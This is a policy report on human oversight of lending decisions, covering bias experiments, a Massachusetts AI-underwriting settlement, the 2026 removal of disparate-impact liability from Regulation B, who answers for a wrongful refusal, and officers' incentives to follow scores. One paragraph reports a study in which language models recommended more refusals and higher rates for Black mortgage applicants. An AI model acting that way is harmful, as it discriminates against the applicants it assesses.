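Lenders and lawmakers often present human review as a safeguard against biased software. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in the experiment described earlier, in which bankers and human resources staff often ignored accurate AI grades. Some participants saw recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated by gender, and others saw recommendations from an AI programmed to be fair.

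Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases whether or not the AI was biased. They were choosing between two people, so a coin toss would have matched the advice half the time. They weren't spotting the bias, and people who ignore advice this often weaken its accurate parts as much as any bias it contains. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but did not eliminate it, because participants were biased themselves.

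Lenders can't assume that the software is unbiased either. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary of research by Robert Bartlett and co-authors, reports that lenders who deal with customers in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. But minority borrowers still paid more at the algorithmic lenders. Bhutta and colleagues, who did find a difference in rejections at algorithmic lenders, point out that Bartlett's rejection estimates don't account for credit scores, which may explain why the results differ.

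Donald Bowen and three co-authors gave language models real mortgage applications, changing only the applicant's race or credit score. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* reports that the models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and that these disparities can be eliminated. A credit model that isn't given race can't produce this particular disparity, but a tool that drafts a memo from a whole file may well receive a name and address, which can indicate race.

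A score can also be unfair because it is less precise for one group, even if it is right on average for every group. Bhutta and colleagues cite work by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson on this kind of noise in credit reports. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants have a 5% risk of default and the other 40 have a 40% risk. If their credit files are detailed, the model can distinguish them, and the bank approves the 60. If their files are nearly empty, the model gives all 100 the average risk of 19%, which is above the 16.7% break-even point, and the bank refuses everyone. The bank will therefore refuse good borrowers from a group with thinner files when it would accept equally good borrowers from another group.

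Software alone can't correct this kind of unfairness because the missing facts aren't in the data, but officers can. The unfairness also complicates the examiner's test. Among applicants with the same score, those with thin files include more people whom an officer could identify as good risks with a phone call, so careful officers should grant that group more low-side overrides. Equal override rates at equal scores rule out one kind of discrimination, but they could also mean that officers aren't making those phone calls.

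### The Massachusetts settlement

On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced that the student lender Earnest Operations would pay $2.5 million in a settlement that dealt with both the model and the overrides. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the company had allegedly failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would harm non-white and non-citizen consumers.

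According to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), Earnest had used a three-stage algorithmic process since 2014. Its "knockout rules" automatically refused applicants regardless of the rest of their file, and one of them excluded anyone without at least a green card. The model also used the average default rate of former students at the applicant's college, which the attorney general said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more than white ones. A graduate with a good income and no missed payments would lose points because of how other people from the same college had repaid.

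The Massachusetts attorney general's investigation of a student loan lender covered manual underwriting as well as software. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations* reports the allegation that both the models and the override processes lacked appropriate oversight and that the company hadn't assessed them for discriminatory effects. The complaint was about missing tests and controls, so a lender could avoid it by producing the table in the examiner's example every quarter.

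Earnest signed an assurance of discontinuance in place of a court order, so no court ruled on the allegations. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) says the company must develop and maintain a detailed governance structure for its models. The case rested on the state's consumer protection act and ECOA, and the federal claim would be harder to bring now.

### Disparate impact after April 2026

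Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". A refused applicant or an agency first had to show that a particular rule disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could defend the rule by showing that it met a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The challenger could still win by showing that a less harmful rule would meet that need equally well. For example, a lender might prove that the default rate at an applicant's college predicts default, but still lose because a less harmful model using the applicant's own income and payment record predicts it just as well.

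The CFPB removed the effects test in the rule that took effect in July 2026, and Regulation B now states that ECOA doesn't provide for it. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), the new commentary makes an exception for neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or harm a group.

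The change protects decisions made by models more than those made by officers. An officer who gives white applicants more overrides because of their race is still breaking the law. A model has no intentions, so a challenger must now show that the people who chose its inputs intended to discriminate, and those people may never have thought about race.

Proving disparate treatment by officers may also become harder in practice. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact even before the rule and told Congress it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Override rates are statistical evidence. Few officers will write down that they refused someone because of race, so an agency that waits for direct evidence will find very little of the discrimination that override rates can reveal.

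The CFPB argues that ECOA lacks the language about effects found in other laws that allow disparate-impact claims, and that the Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, relied only on legislative history. Supporters of the change also argue that the effects test pushes lenders to consider race in their decisions so that their approval rates look balanced, and that this is itself a form of discrimination.

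Opponents answer that ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that the Supreme Court read similar language to cover discriminatory effects in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 employment case. NCLC adds that Congress, the courts and regulators had accepted the effects test for 50 years. It also says the change follows an April 2025 executive order telling agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

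The opponents' historical argument is strong evidence of how people understood the statute, but a court that starts from the text may give it little weight. The CFPB's argument has a similar weakness, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

### The lawsuits and what survives

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The plaintiffs in the Washington case, which began in May, didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so it has applied to lenders since July. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that the two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the plaintiffs may struggle to show standing, the right to sue, because an organisation must prove that the rule directly interfered with its core activities. Two of the plaintiffs are companies that test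 lenders' models for bias, and they can at least argue that lenders now have less reason to hire them.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the other case in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The two courts could reach different conclusions, and an appeal is likely whoever wins. Even if a court overturns the rule, a lender probably won't be liable under ECOA for what its model did in the meantime, because the act protects lenders that complied with the rule in good faith.

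Disparate impact also survives in other laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows such claims, and the CFPB can't change that by amending Regulation B. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists the loans that fall outside that act, including credit cards, personal loans, most car finance and some small-business credit. Some states still recognise disparate impact, including Illinois and New Jersey, which the article names as the most notable.

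| Type of loan | Officers treat similar applicants differently | A neutral rule or model harms one group |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | ECOA and the Fair Housing Act | Fair Housing Act, and some state laws |
| Credit card, personal, car or student loan | ECOA | Some state laws |
| Small-business loan not secured on a home | ECOA | Some state laws |

Because of the executive order, federal agencies are unlikely to bring disparate-impact cases even over mortgages, so enforcement will mostly come from states and private lawsuits. Refused applicants will seldom have the evidence they need, which is in other people's applications. Their rights also now depend on the type of lender. Strict savings requirements, for example, may account for part of the unexplained gap in mortgage refusals. A Black applicant can still challenge such a requirement under federal law if a mortgage lender imposes it, but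 if a car lender does, the applicant's rights depend on the state.

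## Who answers for a wrong lending decision

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a loan of 10,000, and their credit file has the gap described in the first section. A card issuer never reported the card's limit to the credit bureau, so the bank's scoring model, which it bought from a vendor, treats a card that is 18% used as 90% used and gives the applicant a score of 590 instead of the correct 640. Officers at this bank read every file, and the policy is to refuse anyone below 600. The file includes a card statement that shows the limit, which the applicant sent as proof of address, but the officer overlooks it and refuses the loan.

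The refusal is wrong because it rests on a false fact. It would be wrong even if this applicant would have defaulted, as about one in eleven people who score 640 do. With the correct score, the bank would have expected to earn about 545. The officer, the manager who set the cutoff, the bank, the vendor and the credit bureau all contributed to the mistake, but the applicant has a useful legal claim against very few of them.

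### The lender

A creditor that breaks ECOA must compensate the applicant for actual damages, according to the act's text in the Justice Department's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The act bans discrimination and requires honest reasons, but it doesn't oblige a lender to approve a creditworthy applicant. This bank has probably broken no law, because it treated the applicant as it would have treated anyone with the same data and its notice correctly gives card use as the main reason.

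The applicant has to rely on the notice, which should lead them to the missing limit. Disputing the omission and reapplying could take a month or two, and nobody has to compensate the applicant for the delay.

The bank would be in more trouble if the notice gave the wrong reason. If the officer meant to select card use from a menu but clicked on income, the bank could plead "inadvertent error". According to the law firm Rogers Towers, this defence covers mechanical, electronic and clerical errors if the lender can show that the error was unintentional and that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors. The defence does not apply if the officer deliberately picked an acceptable-sounding reason to hide the real one.

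Colorado's new law will let applicants request a correction and a human review, and the EU's Consumer Credit Directive provides for a review through national law. A British applicant can complain to the lender and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation if it finds that the lender treated the applicant unfairly.

### The officer and the manager who set the cutoff

ECOA defines a creditor as anyone who regularly extends, renews or continues credit, or regularly arranges for someone else to do so. Regulation B's wider definition covers a person who "regularly participates in a credit decision, including setting the terms of the credit" (eCFR). Under the official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, "creditor" includes everyone who participates in the decision.

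Read literally, this covers a loan officer who decides applications every day, and perhaps the manager who set the cutoff. Other lending laws are narrower. The Truth in Lending Act, for example, governs what lenders must disclose about the cost of a loan. McGlinchey's *District Court Dismisses Truth in Lending and Regulation Z Action* reports that the court dismissed a claim under that act against four executives because none of them personally met its definition of a creditor.

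The wider definition rarely matters in practice. Refused applicants have little reason to sue an employee when they can sue the bank, which has more money and is generally liable for what its staff do at work. In this case there is also no violation for which the officer could share liability.

The officer therefore answers to the employer, which can reprimand them, cut their bonus or dismiss them if it discovers the mistake. US bank supervisors can also ban people from banking, but they must show personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. Overlooking one card statement does not meet that standard.

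The manager is even harder to hold accountable. The cutoff of 600 is sensible because it is the break-even point. The manager's mistake was letting officers refuse people without checking whether a card limit was missing. With one extra line in the credit policy requiring that check, officers would have caught the error here and in every similar file, whereas a more careful officer would have caught it only in their own files. Even so, a US applicant has no claim against a manager for leaving out that line.

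### The model vendor

A bank can't pass its legal duties to a supplier. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the three federal bank supervisors issued in 2023, says that a bank is as responsible for outsourced work as for its own. Winston & Strawn's *US Federal Banking Regulators Release Final Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Risk Management* adds that supervisors may take enforcement action over violations by the bank or its third party.

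This guidance may soon change. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists proposed new guidance on third-party risk, dated 11 September 2026 and open for comment. The April 2026 guidance on model risk also discusses vendors' models but, according to the ABA Banking Journal, sets no enforceable standards. All of these documents are for banks, so they don't cover a car lender or an online lender without a bank charter.

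Regulation B applies to all lenders. Under its commentary, a lender must validate a scoring system on its own data, even if it bought the system or built it from several lenders' records. This requirement is part of the rules on which systems may use an applicant's age. The commentary suggests comparing delinquency rates across score bands, but that check would miss the error in this example because the bank has no repayment records for people it refused at 590.

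A vendor might itself count as a creditor if it "participates" in decisions. The commentary gives the example of a company that influences a lender by saying whether it will buy the loan. But a federal court took a narrower view in a case about Wells Fargo's policy of not buying mortgages that other lenders had made on the basis of Section 8 income, a form of federal housing assistance. According to the law firm Locke Lord (2017), the court held that this policy didn't make Wells Fargo liable, although the CFPB had argued that the definition of a creditor was broad enough to cover the bank.

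A vendor that sells a scorecard and leaves the cutoff to the bank looks rather like Wells Fargo, since it influences thousands of decisions but makes none of them. A company whose model approves applicants and sets their interest rates looks much more like a participant. Even then, under Regulation B, a creditor is responsible for another creditor's violation only if it knew or had reasonable notice of what the other was doing.

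In the example, the vendor answers to the bank under their contract, if at all. The applicant isn't a party to that contract and generally can't enforce it. The bank could ask the vendor to compensate it for the good customers it lost, but the vendor would probably reply that its manual explains how the model handles missing limits. The bank would also have to prove how many good customers it lost, and it has no records of that.

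European law gives applicants more protection. Under the Schufa judgment, a credit bureau's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* suggests that the same reasoning could in principle apply to other companies that supply scores.

### The credit bureau and the card issuer

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires US credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. If a consumer disputes an entry, the bureau must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete whatever is wrong or unverifiable. If a bureau negligently breaks these rules, consumers can sue it for the resulting harm. This is the applicant's strongest claim, but it is hard to apply to a missing credit limit because the report contains no false figure and the bureau passed on exactly what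 the card issuer sent.

The card issuer made the original omission. Under federal guidelines, companies that report to bureaus should include the credit limit if they have it, because leaving it out can mislead lenders. But a consumer can't sue an issuer for the omission itself, only for failing to investigate properly after the consumer disputes the entry through the bureau. An applicant who never discovers the omission therefore has no claim against the issuer.

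### Licences for mortgage originators

In the United States, the SAFE Act of 2008 requires people who take applications for home loans and offer or negotiate terms for pay to register in a national database. Those who work for non-bank lenders must also hold a state licence, which requires at least 20 hours of training, a test and a background check. The state can revoke the licence.

These rules cover mortgage salespeople. An employed underwriter who works under supervision and doesn't negotiate with the public usually needs no licence. If the example were a mortgage, the salesperson who collected the card statement would have a licence that could be revoked, but the underwriter who ignored it would not. Officers who decide personal, car or small-business loans need no comparable federal licence. Revoking a licence also doesn't compensate the refused applicant or get them the loan.

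### Senior managers and certified staff in the United Kingdom

British regulators can hold individuals responsible under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which was introduced in 2016 after the financial crisis. Regulators approve the people in a firm's most senior roles, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. When the firm breaks a rule in that person's area, the regulator can act against them if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

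Certified staff rank below them and hold jobs that could cause significant harm to the firm or its customers. The firm must check every year that they are fit and proper for the job. Some loan officers may be certified, depending on their role. Since 2017, conduct rules that include a duty to act with due skill, care and diligence have covered other bank staff, so the officer in the example would in theory answer directly to the regulator.

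In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the UK government announced that it would loosen the regime by taking certification out of the statute and leaving regulators to write any replacement. Firms had complained of thousands of annual assessments and said that the certificate had become a formality. A minority of respondents said that certification supports individual accountability among staff below the top level, many of whom work closest to customers.

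The bill was at committee stage in the House of Lords in July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), and the firm expects regulators to keep some requirements for these staff in their own rules. Meanwhile, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has made smaller changes, most of which took effect on 24 April 2026, according to its *PS26/6* (2026).

Automation makes it harder for senior managers to prove they took "reasonable steps". According to Simmons & Simmons' summary of the Mills Review, a July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, the difficulty arises with systems that act within set boundaries while people monitor them. It may be clear which senior manager is responsible, but hard for that manager to show that anyone had meaningful control. The review calls for more guidance, and none of the responses it received argued for a different model of accountability.

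The steps are easier to list for an ordinary scorecard. A senior manager could show that the bank counts files with missing limits, requires officers to look for them and checks a sample of refusals. A manager who relied on the vendor's assurance that the model was sound might have more trouble. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* describes an earlier case against Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, as mainly about internal reporting and verifying confirmations from others.

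### How often regulators sanction individuals

The FCA's *Enforcement data* shows that the regulator fined more individuals than firms in the year to March 2026, though firms paid about 95% of the money.

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms fined | 16 | 7 |
| Total fines on firms | £179.1 million | £122.0 million |
| Individuals fined | 13 | 18 |
| Total fines on individuals | £7.3 million | £7.0 million |
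| Full or partial bans on individuals | 30 | 21 |

Few if any of these 18 people were probably loan officers. More than 75% of the FCA's enforcement work concerns financial crime, and the FCA has no separate enforcement category for lending decisions. It fined 12 individuals for market abuse, who probably make up two-thirds of the 18.

Sanctions under the senior managers regime itself are much rarer. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a response to a freedom of information request, gives the outcomes of 47 investigations between 2016 and 2020.

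| Outcome | Senior managers | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fine or public censure | 1 | 0 |
| Ban | 1 | 0 |
| Written undertaking | 1 | 1 |
| No further formal action | 15 | 28 |

The last row includes cases where the regulator found too little evidence or dealt with the problem another way, such as through supervision. The figures are old, but successful actions have remained rare. When the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, £118,808, it was only the third successful action since 2016 against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, according to JD Supra's *Former Chief Executive of Bank Fined*. That case is the closest to lending because it involved limits on a bank's large exposures. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes two more recent cases, both about what senior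 managers had failed to disclose.

American fair-lending cases also tend to penalize the firm rather than individuals. Earnest, not its underwriters or managers, paid the Massachusetts settlement. In a case against a Chicago mortgage company, the CFPB named the owner because he had allegedly received more than $2.4 million from the company, not because of any lending decision. The CFPB's *Townstone Financial, Inc. and Barry Sturner* records that the court dismissed the claim against the owner in 2024, on the same day it ordered the company to pay a penalty.

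The British regime rarely leads to sanctions, but the threat of one may still make senior managers more careful. A loan officer, however, has little to fear from a regulator for either following a bad score or overriding a good one, and cares instead about how the employer reacts.

### Why following the score is safer for the officer

Suppose the officer in the example had noticed the card limit, and that officers at this bank can override a score but can't correct it. The officer now knows that the applicant's real probability of default is about 9.1%, so approving the loan is clearly in the bank's interest. Suppose also that the bank's bonus scheme credits an officer with 20 for each loan approved by override that is repaid, and that the officer loses 300 in bonus and standing for each one that defaults. These amounts are invented.

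| Officer's decision | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the score and refuse | Bank 0, officer 0 | Bank 0, officer 0 |
| Override and approve | Bank +1,200, officer +20 | Bank −6,000, officer −300 |

On average, the bank gains 545 from an override, but the officer loses 9 (0.909 × 20 − 0.091 × 300). An officer who thinks only of their own position will therefore refuse an applicant they know is a good risk.

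The bank breaks even at a 16.7% probability of default, but the officer breaks even at 20 ÷ 320, or 6.3%. The officer therefore has reason to reject applicants between those two figures, even though the bank would expect to profit from lending to them.

The penalty for an override that ends in default is so large because the override is easy to find. Two years later, a manager opens the file and sees a score of 590, a cutoff of 600, the officer's name and an unpaid loan, but nobody remembers that the odds of repayment were ten to one. If the officer refuses an applicant who then borrows elsewhere and repays, this bank has no record of the repayment. Refusing an applicant with a good score is equally safe for the officer, because the bank never sees those applicants repay either.

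Officers with volume targets can instead be biased towards approval. At the European bank, officers changed customers' debt figures to get the customers past the cutoff. Those customers then had a passing rating, so a later default looked like the model's mistake. In both situations, the officer is safest when the score on file supports the decision.

### The officer as a crumple zone

Some researchers argue that putting a person next to a model mainly gives the organisation someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, while the nearest human operator takes the blame for something they had little power to control.

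Elish's main historical example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system held too much water, and part of the reactor's core melted. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and managers had known for weeks about the blockage that started the accident. The press still blamed human error in the weeks that followed. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but focusing on them leaves out the people who designed the controls and put off the repairs.

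The officer with the card statement is in a similar position. They missed something, and a manager could truthfully say so to close the matter quickly. Whether it is fair to blame them depends on what the screen showed and how much time they had. If it showed "card use 90%" and they had five minutes per file, they had little reason to suspect that a limit was missing. If it showed "limit not reported", they should have looked for it.

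The analogy fits defaults better than refusals, however, because investigators and newspapers examine a nuclear accident, while usually only the applicant questions a wrongful refusal. In such cases the officer instead protects the bank legally, since a genuine human review can keep the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR even if the reviewer missed the error.

Ben Green, who worked on the earlier experiment in which people predicted loan defaults, makes a similar point in the second of his two criticisms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

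Green's first criticism is that people can't do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Judging whether a prediction is right can also be harder than making one, and organisations usually adopt a model because it predicts better than the staff who then have to check it.

The other criticism is that a human reviewer makes a flawed system look safe and moves responsibility from the people who chose it to the people who use it. Green describes a Black man whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition system falsely matched him. The companies that made the system blamed the police, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. Green thinks that leaders and vendors should answer for the decision to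 buy the system and keep using it.

Evidence from lending weakens the first criticism. Reviewers improved on the model in some of the earlier trials, including those at the Asian microloan company and Credit2B. Green wrote before most of these experiments and was discussing government, with many examples involving judges and police. But Green's argument about responsibility applies even to reliable reviewers, because treating them as the people in charge would let leaders and vendors off too lightly.

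### Giving reviewers authority as well as blame

Banks can answer these criticisms by changing what the officer is able to do, what the bank records and who has to explain the errors. They could also remove the officer, but then nobody would find the card statement.

**Named reviewers with authority.** Naming a reviewer on the file helps only if that person could have changed the result. The EU's AI Act and the OCC's November 2026 framework both call for reviewers with authority. In the example, the most useful power is to enter the correct limit and run the score again. The applicant then scores 640 and passes, so the approval is no longer an override, and a later default wouldn't count against the officer. Since officers at the European bank abused a similar power, the software should accept a correction only with a supporting document, and a colleague should check some of the corrections.

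**Reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding.** Green lists written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides among the measures that researchers should test. Used alone, they could make the incentive problem worse, because a busy officer has another reason to agree with the score if disagreeing takes ten minutes and a signature while agreeing takes one click. A bank could even out the effort by asking officers who refuse an applicant to name the document that confirms the main factor against the applicant. In this case, the officer would have had to look for the card limit. At two minutes each, 40 refusals would take 80 minutes of the day, so a bank might ask for this only near the cutoff. Officers may also start pasting in stock phrases, which seeded test files would expose.

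If a bank ties officers' pay to loan quality, the penalty for a default has to be in proportion to the bank's own loss. In the example, the bank loses five times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, but the officer loses fifteen times as much. Cutting the officer's penalty from 300 to 100 would make the ratios equal, and the officer would then gain an average of 9 by approving the applicant. A bonus based only on the default rate would be the worst design, because an officer could earn it by refusing everyone who looked doubtful. The Chinese lender avoided this in July 2024 by giving equal weight to the number of approvals and their default rate. A bank should also judge overrides as a group, since one default is expected among 11 such loans.

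The law already puts most of the responsibility on the lender, but a lender can't correct refusals it never examines. It could have a second officer check 200 randomly chosen refusals every quarter for factual errors, which would take about 67 hours at 20 minutes each. If 3% of refusals rested on bad data, the sample would include about six. That is enough to show a manager a recurring problem, such as missing card limits, which the manager can fix for everyone by changing the policy.

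The objection to holding the institution responsible is that its shareholders pay the fines, while the people who made the decisions may have moved on. Britain addresses this by making a named senior manager responsible for each area. That manager can change the score cutoff, the workload and the choice of vendor, none of which the loan officer controls.

Green goes further and proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, including evidence that any human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. The public doesn't vote on private banks' algorithms, but a banking supervisor could require the same evidence. A bank that describes its officers as a safeguard against bad scores would have to show how many planted errors they catch. If they failed to notice most of the missing card limits, the bank could no longer count on them to catch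 other errors.
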